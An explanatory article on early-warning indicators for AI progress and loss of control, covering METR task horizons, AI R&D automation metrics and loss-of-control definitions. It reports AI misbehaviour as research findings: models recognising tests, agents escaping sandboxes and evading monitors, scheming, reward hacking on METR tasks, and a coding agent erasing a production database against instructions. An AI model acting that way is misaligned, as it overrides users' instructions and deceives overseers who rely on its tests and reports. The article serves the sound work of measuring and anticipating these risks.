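# Early-warning indicators for AI capability and control

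## What is an early-warning indicator, and what would these ones warn of?

An early-warning indicator is a quantity that people measure repeatedly because it should change before a harm occurs, early enough for them to act. Public authorities use such indicators for floods and epidemics. Researchers, companies and governments now also collect them for artificial intelligence (AI), especially general-purpose AI. Unlike older systems, which each did one specialised job, general-purpose models can write software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer.

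The measurements concern three dangers. AI systems may speed up AI development. AI systems that work on their own may act, or keep running, outside the environments people gave them. AI may also develop faster than people and institutions can respond.

The case for measuring in advance rests on what the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities grow quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. Indicators let people decide beforehand how much evidence will be enough, though they do not remove the dilemma.

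### Indicator, threshold and response

An indicator only provides a reading. A threshold is a reading at which a response agreed in advance is due, and the response is the action someone then takes. Discussions of AI risk often conflate the three, but they should be kept separate, as the example of a river shows.

The US National Weather Service records a river's stage, the height of its surface above a fixed reference level. It also sets an action stage, the height at which the Service or its local partners must start to prepare for possible flooding. A manual at the forecast office usually lists the preparations. Flood stage is the height above which the water begins to endanger lives, property or commerce. The river's stage is the indicator, action stage is the threshold, the preparations are the response, and flood stage marks the start of the harm. The indicator, the threshold or the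 response can fail even when the other two work. A gauge can stick, the action stage can be too close to flood stage to leave enough time, or the water can pass action stage without anyone starting the preparations.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found that experts did not agree on the best warning signs and that there was no clear threshold for an emergency response. It also found that containment might fail if an AI system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed.

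Lead time is the time between an alarm and the event it warns of. NOAA's data series *Severe weather warnings for flash floods* measures it as the number of minutes between when a warning is issued and when a flood begins in the same area. The national average includes floods that had no warning, so an agency cannot improve its figure by leaving out the ones it failed to foresee. The lead time needed depends on the response. Forty minutes is enough to close a riverside road but not to raise a levee.

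A flood warning system can fail by warning of a flood that doesn't come, which is a false alarm, or by giving no warning of one that does, which is a miss. The National Weather Service (2006) counts both when it scores its winter storm warnings, and the same arithmetic works for floods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office issues 12 warnings in a year, that floods follow 8 of them, and that 2 more floods arrive without warning. The office has detected 8 of 10 floods, or 80%, and its false alarm ratio is 4 out of 12, or 33%. A lower action stage would catch more floods and give longer notice of them, but it would also produce more false alarms. The National Weather Service issues warnings and advisories once its confidence in an event exceeds 80%, which accepts some false alarms so that warnings can go out earlier.

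Indicators also differ in timing. Heavy rain upstream is a leading indicator of a flood because it comes first, and insurance claims are a lagging indicator because they come during the flood or after it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies this distinction to AI. Benchmarks, which are standardised tests of what a model can do, may lead because a capability exists before anyone puts it to use, but they reproduce real working conditions poorly. Information from inside AI companies describes real use but tends to lag. Hiring figures may lag so far that a company sidelines its human researchers before its payroll changes.

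River forecasters have two advantages that nobody has with AI. Floods recur, so an office can compare its many past warnings with past floods and work out how often it errs. The gravest AI outcomes have not happened, so people must use judgement to estimate how often a threshold for them would give a false alarm or miss a real danger. Measuring a river also doesn't change how it rises, whereas an AI model may behave differently in a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, which means dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Evaluation awareness is the term researchers use for a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test.

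The literature uses "indicator" in different senses. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, which borrows the Indications and Warning method of intelligence agencies, uses it for a type of behaviour, such as deception, and uses "indication" for a documented case of that behaviour. For a type of behaviour to be an indicator in the way a river's stage is, somebody must count how often it occurs, using the same method each time.

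### The improvement loop

The computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that the first machine more intelligent than people would set off an "intelligence explosion", in which machines improve themselves. The modern version of this idea has more steps, most of which people can observe.

As AI models become able to complete longer pieces of technical work unaided, their developers hand them more of the work of building AI. Each researcher then gets more done and new methods arrive sooner, so the next models come earlier and take over still more of the work.

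Each link has an indicator. The task horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks it and calls it the time horizon. AI R&D (research and development) automation is the share of AI development work that AI systems do. Uplift is how many times more work a person gets done with AI than without it. Acceleration is the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate in an earlier reference period. Calculating it requires a measure of progress, such as a capabilities index, which merges many benchmarks into one score.

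Toner and colleagues describe two ways the loop could cause harm, though speed is not harmful in itself. As AI systems do more of the research, people see and understand less of it and find it harder to identify flaws in the resulting models. As progress speeds up, everyone has less time to notice and react to new capabilities.

Whether the loop would close is the main point of dispute. Some participants at the workshop expected each round of automation to pay for the next, until productivity had risen a hundredfold or a thousandfold. Others expected automation to spread while its returns shrank, so that capabilities level off. A further group pointed to bottlenecks, and here a rule from computer science called Amdahl's law gives the argument a definite form. If AI does a fraction *p* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process speeds up by a factor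 of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If 80% of the work is done ten times faster, the work as a whole speeds up about 3.6 times. Even if that 80% is done instantly, the overall speedup is only 5 times, because the remaining 20% takes as long as before. Automation can therefore be high while acceleration is modest, and neither is a reliable measure of the other. New kinds of work that only people can do may also keep appearing, in which case progress could be rapid with researchers still central to it.

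Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the matter in advance, since each side can explain away evidence against its view. Experts disagree about which obstacles are permanent and which AI will soon overcome. Toner and colleagues arrange AI research tasks on a ladder, from engineering through running experiments to proposing ideas and setting direction. Evidence about the top of the ladder may appear only shortly before full automation, leaving little warning, so they suggest measuring how fast AI systems climb the lower rungs.

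### Agents outside their assigned environment

An agent is an AI model that works through many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. Developers often confine agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what they can reach. A monitor is a program, often another AI model, that reads an agent's actions and flags anything that looks wrong. It may also read the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts.

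Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a severe outcome. The AI system must have the capabilities to undermine human control, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must have deployed it where it has, or can gain, the opportunity to do so. That opportunity depends on ordinary decisions about access and permissions. For example, an agent that can rent cloud computers has opportunities that a customer service chatbot lacks. The propensity can come from misalignment, a model's tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers or users intend, or from a person who instructs the system to evade control. It need not involve anything like malice.

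The next failures in the chain begin when an agent steps outside its sandbox or its instructions and no monitor flags it. People then fail to stop the agent before it obtains passwords, money or computing power, or copies itself to another machine. After that, shutting down the original no longer solves the problem.

Test results and incident counts show how often the initial step occurs. The monitor evasion rate, the share of unwanted acts in a defined test that raise no alarm, covers the second step. Control latency, the time from the start of an unwanted act until it is stopped, covers the third. Reducing latency helps only if the act is then stopped before the agent can establish itself elsewhere. Evaluation awareness affects every test figure, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will produce misleadingly reassuring results.

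This danger can also arise from the improvement loop. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) describes how an AI system that does AI research could pass its misalignment on to the models it helps to build. The map assumes a highly capable system that already does AI research and tends to scheme, meaning that it covertly pursues goals its developer does not share. Those are large assumptions, and the tendency to scheme is the hardest to check because a scheming system would hide the evidence.

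### What counts as loss of control

Loss of control is the last step in this chain. In its simplest sense, the term means that people can no longer stop or correct what an AI system does. It is unsettled how long this must last, or how harmful it must be, to count as loss of control. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes a policy practitioner who called the term "poorly defined to date", and notes that a chatbot bypassing a guardrail would technically qualify.

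*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares competing definitions of loss of control. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The first *International AI Safety Report* requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". These definitions can classify the same event differently. For example, a coding agent once erased a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The European definition arguably covers this case, because the users failed to direct the agent reliably, but the report's definition does not, because they easily regained control.

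Stix and colleagues then turned from definitions to scenarios. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official or expert definitions, and kept the 12 concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They placed these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and distinguished three degrees:

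- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion in damage, adapted from a US government threshold for events of national importance.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction.

The degrees are more useful as labels than as measurements. The researchers had no separate data on persistence, so they used the same damage estimate for both axes. Their graph therefore cannot show a harm that is mild but irreversible, or one that is severe but brief. The least damaging of the 12 scenarios costs about $30 billion, so none of them falls in the Deviation band, although the erased database belongs there.

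Even so, the distinction matters for anyone who sets an alarm. If every deviation counts as loss of control, the alarm sounds constantly and people learn to ignore it. An alarm that counts only the strict degree sounds too late to serve as a warning. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) covers only cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", a sensible limit for planning a response to catastrophe but a poor one for early warning. It is more practical to count deviations, in the hope that they become more frequent or more serious before anything worse occurs. No one has yet been able to test whether they will.

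Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, distinguish control from alignment, because a misaligned system may remain under control if the safeguards around it are strong enough. They also distinguish active loss of control, in which an AI system circumvents or resists oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people delegate decisions until they can no longer follow or reverse them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that disruption alone can cause people to lose control, without any AI gaining it. Counts of sandbox escapes would not reveal passive loss of control, because no agent would have crossed a boundary.

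### Development that outruns institutions

The remaining danger is that AI could change faster than people can respond, even without a runaway loop or a disobedient agent. As AI capabilities improve and companies put them to use, researchers, officials and the public take time to notice what has changed, understand it and agree on a response. If the next change arrives before they finish, their response will be out of date.

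A quantity such as the task horizon keeps growing while people prepare a response. If its doubling time, the time it takes to double, is *D* and the response takes time *R*, it grows by a factor of 2^(*R*/*D*) before the response is ready. For example, if a law takes two years to come into effect and the task horizon doubles every six months, the horizon will be 16 times longer by then. If the doubling time is three months, it will be 256 times longer. The factor is smaller if institutions respond faster or developers slow down.

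Secrecy lengthens the delay. Toner and colleagues warn that AI research could accelerate enormously inside companies with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside them. They propose tracking the gap between the models companies use internally and those they release. But they also note that AI systems skilled at AI research may still need new data and slow trial and error before they can do much in medicine or manufacturing, which would give institutions back some of the time they need to respond.

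The indicators for this danger are therefore the technology's acceleration and doubling times, and the time people in institutions take to detect, stop and report an incident. A few organisations take these measurements, including METR, the research group Epoch AI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Indicator | What is measured | Unit | Who measures it |
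|---|---|---|---|
| Task horizon | Length of task a model completes at a stated success rate | Hours of skilled human work | METR |
| AI R&D automation | Work of developing AI that AI systems do | Share of tasks or work | AI developers |
| Uplift | Work done with AI compared with work done without it | Multiple | METR, AI developers |
| Capabilities index | Combined results on many benchmarks | Index points | Epoch AI, Anthropic |
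| Acceleration | Current rate of progress compared with an earlier period | Ratio | METR, AI developers |
| Out-of-bounds acts | Agents' steps outside their sandbox or instructions | Share of test runs; number of incidents | AI developers, AI Security Institute |
| Monitor evasion rate | Unwanted acts that raise no alarm | Share of acts in a defined test | AI developers, AI Security Institute |
| Evaluation awareness | Signs that a model recognises a test | Share of test runs | AI developers, AI Security Institute |
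| Control latency | Time from the start of an unwanted act to its end | Minutes, hours or days | AI developers, who hold the logs |

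## How long a task can AI complete on its own?

METR introduced the task horizon in March 2025, and its chart of rising horizons has become the best-known picture of AI progress. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The human time is only a measure of difficulty, and the model's own working time isn't part of the calculation. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

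### How METR measures it

METR starts with a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version in use from January 2026 has 228 tasks, ranging from looking up a fact to doing work that takes a person more than a day. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

Skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, are then timed on the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. Each task typically gets about four attempts (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the influence of one very slow attempt. For example, if three people needed 1, 2 and 4 hours, the task would count as 2 hours long. METR had no valid measurement for 29%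 of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

Next, METR tests the model on the same tasks. It connects the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps, and adjusts this set-up on a small, separate group of tasks. It then runs the model six independent times on each task in the main set. Reviewers check the runs for cheating and for cases where the model ran out of its text allowance. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

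The last step is to fit a curve that relates success to task length. METR's original method uses logistic regression, a standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t*. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. The number *α* reflects the model's ability, and *β* sets how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from 1 hour to 2 makes as much difference as going from 8 hours to 16. The horizon at any success rate *q* follows by solving for *t*:

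*t* = 2^((*α* − log(*q* / (1 − *q*))) / *β*)

At a success rate of 50% the logarithm of the odds is zero, so the horizon is simply 2^(*α*/*β*).

A hypothetical model with *α* = 1.2 and *β* = 0.6, with time measured in hours, has a 50% horizon of 2², or 4 hours. Its 80% horizon is only about 48 minutes.

| Human time for the task (invented example) | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
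| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 23% |
| 64 hours | 8% |

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is wide because the model's success declines slowly as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length multiplies its odds of success by about 0.55. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, which fall to even after 2.3 doublings, when the task is about five times as long. If success fell twice as steeply (*β* = 1.2) and the 50% horizon were still 4 hours, the 80% horizon would be about 1 hour 48 minutes.

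Real models show a similar gap. When METR first measured OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (2025), posted on the forum LessWrong. The 50% horizon was thus about 5.5 times as long as the 80% one. For work in which errors have serious consequences, even 80% is a low standard. The invented model would have a 99% horizon of little more than a minute. METR does not report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

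A model may consistently complete some tasks at its 50% horizon and consistently fail others of the same length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In their data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs ended all in success or all in failure, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent and the fitted probabilities correct. Running a model again therefore helps less than its average success rate would suggest, and task length leaves out much of what makes a task hard for a particular model.

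### From minutes to a work week

METR's first dataset, published in March 2025, showed the time horizon of the leading models doubling about every 7 months from 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 revision, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only 5 of these 31 longer tasks and used estimates for the rest.

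In METR's figures for the two collections, the doubling time depends heavily on where the trend begins. The last column converts each doubling time into growth over a year.

| Models included in the trend | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Yearly growth, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
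| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The first row adds little new information about the early years because METR reused the oldest models' previous results instead of testing them again. The bottom row is based on few models. Even so, both collections show faster growth in the later periods, and someone who had planned around the 7-month figure would have expected much less progress in 2026 than occurred.

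The next table gives the horizons of some leading models and the month METR first reported on each. The first four rows use METR's January 2026 estimates. METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, so its later estimates can differ slightly.

| Model | First reported | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | April 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
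| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

On 20 November 2026 METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, between the January figures for models since 2023 and for models since 2024. The new rate confirms rapid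 growth but does not by itself show that growth has sped up again.

Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. In one, they designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. Faisal also reports that none was good enough for METR to use, but says Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". These accounts are compatible if the bar is lower than the quality METR needs for its own research. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

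There are too few such tasks yet to support a trend like the one for software, but they bear on whether the growth in the main chart extends to work that is hard to check. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a program can check the answer. Programs can also check the answers to METR's main tasks, so part of the horizon's growth may come from training that carries over poorly to choosing a research direction, where nobody can check the answer quickly.

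### Where the measurements run out

To reliably estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs tasks on both sides of that point, including long ones at which the model mostly fails. By early 2026 it was running short of these long tasks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a human more than 8 hours. Researchers call this saturation, meaning that a test has become too easy to distinguish strong models from one another.

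The horizon chart became least informative for the most capable models. The first sign of saturation is a wide uncertainty interval. The upper limit of the interval was 2.3 times the central estimate for Opus 4.5 and more than 5 times for Opus 4.6. In May 2026 METR added a notice that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A month later METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. For its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview.

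Longer tasks solve this problem, but timing people on them is expensive. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours of skilled work and yield one human time, or none if everybody fails. Most human times in the November collection are estimates.

If METR overestimated how long every task takes humans by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would not change. If the factor grew with task length, the doubling time would be wrong too. Suppose, for illustration, that the estimates are right for 1-hour tasks but double the true time for tasks listed at 32 hours. An apparent rise in the horizon from 1 hour to 32 would really be a rise from 1 hour to 16. That is four doublings instead of five over the same period, so the true doubling time would be 25% longer than the published one.

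*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data to account for these uncertainties and finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves are less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raises them by 28% to 47%. Whether METR assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks remains untested. If it did, the human times for long tasks would be too short relative to those for shorter tasks, and the doubling time could change.

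Even if the human times were perfectly accurate, difficulty might not rise evenly along the scale. Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption that it rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, and estimated the relationship from the results instead. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. Their tasks went up to only about 30 hours, and they see no reason to expect an even relationship beyond that. A future model's horizon could jump where difficulty rises slowly with task length, or grow slowly where difficulty rises quickly, even if AI ability kept improving at the same rate.

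Gregory Lewis goes further in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (2026), arguing that benchmark scores can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another. If he is right, a doubling time has no clear meaning. However, Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it to hours, and their estimates, once rescaled, nearly matched METR's original chart. This partly supports METR's series, which seems to measure something real about performance on these tasks, even where the label "hours" is doubtful.

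### Changing the tasks changes the answer

When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, even though the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Most new estimates stayed within the old intervals, but the shifts shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth.

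Changing the kind of work has a much larger effect. METR found similar exponential growth in several other fields, but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. In some fields the method fails. Nguyen and Fithian note that on video understanding, METR found little connection between how long a task takes people and how often AI succeeds at it. The curve of success rate against task length is then almost flat, so a horizon has no useful meaning.

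Automatic scoring also makes the tasks cleaner than ordinary work. In a study listed in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of software projects reviewed code changes by AI agents that had passed a popular benchmark's tests. They would have rejected about half of the changes.

### When the model cheats

An agent can pass a test without doing the task, for instance by finding the expected answer or tampering with the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, which several people then review. METR must also decide how to treat a run in which the agent cheated. Counting it as a failure lowers the horizon, even though the model might have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding it avoids both errors but leaves fewer results, and the discarded runs may come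 mostly from the hardest tasks.

How METR scored cheating runs affected its June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than anything else. The estimate was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring method. The lowest figure would put the model behind Claude Mythos Preview, while the highest is more than six work weeks. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the gap between the lowest and highest figures equals about 17 months of progress. METR considered its tasks reliable only up to 16 hours, and the two higher figures are far above that limit.

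Better statistics cannot fix this, because the uncertainty comes from the model's behavior. The cheating is relevant to whether people can control AI systems, but a single capability number does not show it. A time horizon is more informative when the evaluator also publishes the share of runs with cheating and the horizon under each way of scoring those runs.

### Horizons in real company work

An 8-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a professional's daily work. METR acknowledges that its tasks are self-contained, so its human times resemble those of a new employee or freelancer who knows little about the project. Somebody familiar with the code would often be faster. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

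The writer and investor Ramez Naam thinks the gap is large enough to undermine forecasts based on the chart. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons implied by such forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google about work inside the companies. At 80% success, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Judging by the companies' figures, Naam also found that *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid progress towards superhuman AI, overstated the horizons by more than 100 times.

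In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index.

But Naam's ratios compare two different kinds of figures. They set figures from internal company tasks against horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index, because METR had not measured the models directly. An error in that conversion would change the ratio.

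The comparison is also fragile because it uses the 80% level, which is sensitive to impossible tasks. Naam discusses the objection that some company tasks may be impossible. The invented model described earlier has a 4-hour horizon at 50% and a 48-minute horizon at 80%. If 15% of its tasks were impossible at any length, perhaps because the instructions leave out something essential, its 50% horizon would fall by a third, to about 2 hours 40 minutes, and its 80% horizon by four fifths, to about 10 minutes. If more than 20% were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon. Impossible tasks could explain part of the gap, though they would have to make up a large share of the companies' data to explain most of it.

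The more important disagreement is over how fast horizons are growing. If horizons in company work doubled as fast as those on METR's tasks, a 33-fold gap would mean that forecasts were about 18 months early but otherwise right. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If that continues, institutions have far more time than METR's chart suggests. But four months of data from one company cannot establish that the gap is widening, especially at a success level this sensitive to the choice of tasks. Repeating the measurement over a year or two, on a stable set of real tasks, would provide much stronger evidence.

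### What a rising horizon warns of

A rising horizon is an early sign that models will soon be able to complete longer tasks with checkable results. Much of AI development consists of such tasks, including writing code and speeding up training runs. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released in November, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. The horizon is a better guide to progress on verifiable tasks than to whether a model could fully automate that research and development.

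So far, forecasts based on the trend have been too low. In January 2026, Cotra noted that the long-run doubling time implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her own central forecast to 24 hours. By March she considered that much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. In November, METR reported a horizon of one work week, which is between her two forecasts and about twice what the long-run trend implied.

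A longer horizon also lets an agent do more before a person needs to step in. This increases the possible damage if something goes wrong, but it is not evidence that the agent is inclined to cause harm.

The warning may also come too late if large projects do not require long horizons. Cotra notes that a month of software work usually divides into pieces that several people can do in parallel. If AI agents could organise themselves the same way, a horizon of about 80 hours might be enough for projects of any size. She doubts this would work completely, since dividing a six-month project precisely enough could itself take two months. But it might work for many projects, and anyone waiting for a one-year horizon would then miss the change. A colleague has proposed measuring how long a team of people would need, so that a project counts as long only if extra workers could not shorten it.

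The published horizons also lag behind what developers have, because METR publishes them only for models that are already public and does not measure all of those. The chart can still show progress before the wider effects of AI appear. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a company that uses its models internally for that long before releasing them would be working with about twice the published horizon.

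## How much AI research do AI systems already do?

AI R&D automation measures how much of the work of AI research is done by AI systems. A long task horizon is not enough for them to do much of it. Companies also have to give them the work, and the agents have to do it well enough that nobody redoes it. By late 2026, agents at the leading companies did much of the coding, troubleshooting and monitoring, but they did badly when researchers gave them a whole open-ended research question.

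### Fourteen metrics in four families

It takes more than one metric to measure how much AI research AI systems do. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* and sort them by how people would collect the data.

| Family | Source of the data | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Tests of AI systems | Scores on AI research tasks; comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams; staged sabotage to test oversight; tests for misaligned behaviour; computing power needed for a given performance |
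| Survey | Researchers' answers | AI use and productivity gains; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Operational | Records of daily research | Researchers' use of time; defects in AI-made work; attempts by AI systems to subvert research |
| Organisational | Accounts, staffing and rules | Headcount and performance of researchers; uses of computing power; capital share of spending; what AI systems may do without approval |

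One of the experimental metrics compares people working alone, AI systems working alone and mixed teams on the same research tasks. If AI systems do best alone, a company has a reason to take people out of that kind of work. If mixed teams do best, people still add something, and what they add depends on how they are told to work with the AI system. A better result from the mixed team shows that human oversight helps only if the person's job was to check the AI system's work, rather than to do a share of the task. These trials are expensive, and because people's skills differ, results from different years are hard to compare.

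The survey on high-stakes decisions asks people what part AI played in a decision they have just made, such as launching a training run. AI might have proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that they adopted almost unchanged. The survey also asks how they checked AI's work. A company could add these questions to its existing sign-off forms. However, researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations, and their answers do not show whether the decision was good.

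Software on researchers' computers would measure how they divide their time by classifying what is on the screen. The company would report the average and median share of time spent on each activity, including writing code, designing experiments, prompting AI systems and reviewing their output. As a hypothetical example, if researchers spent 40% of their week writing code and 10% directing and checking agents, and these shares swapped a year later, that would be strong evidence of automation. The time spent on checking would also indicate how much oversight people provide. But the software would not measure whether the team achieved more, and it would miss thinking done away from the computer. A change in company priorities could also shift the figures.

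The capital share, an organisational metric, is the percentage of research spending that goes to computing power, or compute:

capital share = (compute costs for R&D / total R&D spending) × 100

For example, a company that spends $600 million on research staff and $400 million on compute has a capital share of 40%. If its compute bill rises to $1.4 billion and its staff costs stay the same, the share rises to 70%. The share could have risen because AI systems took over more of the work, or because the company trained a larger model or paid more for chips. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest reading the capital share together with a breakdown of compute use. A rise in internal inference (running finished models for the company's own staff) is a clearer sign of automation than a rise in training.

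Scores on research tasks are leading indicators, while most of the operational and organisational metrics are lagging ones. Permission lists may be an exception, because a company normally has to let agents start training runs before they do so routinely. Headcount can even rise as a company automates, because AI may make each researcher more valuable as long as some of the work needs people.

The metrics could also miss the most important change. Chan and colleagues describe a company that has automated nearly everything except setting the direction of research. Automating that too could speed up progress dramatically but would barely move most of the metrics.

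### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), that report gives an October average of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day. The median researcher's use was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. This increase fits the title of a data note by Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

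These are measures of activity. An agent that spends the night on a hopeless idea adds as much to the total as one that finds a serious bug. OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finish delegated tasks without help are more informative:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and it left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Over the preceding six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours, so success without help is the better measure of automation.

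The average combines very different success rates for different kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, so its average could have changed even if agents had not improved. For example, if a company delegated only these two kinds of work, with these success rates, agents would succeed at 30% of tasks when training-run checks made up 10% of the total, and at 46% when they made up 39%. OpenAI acknowledges that better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain its increase.

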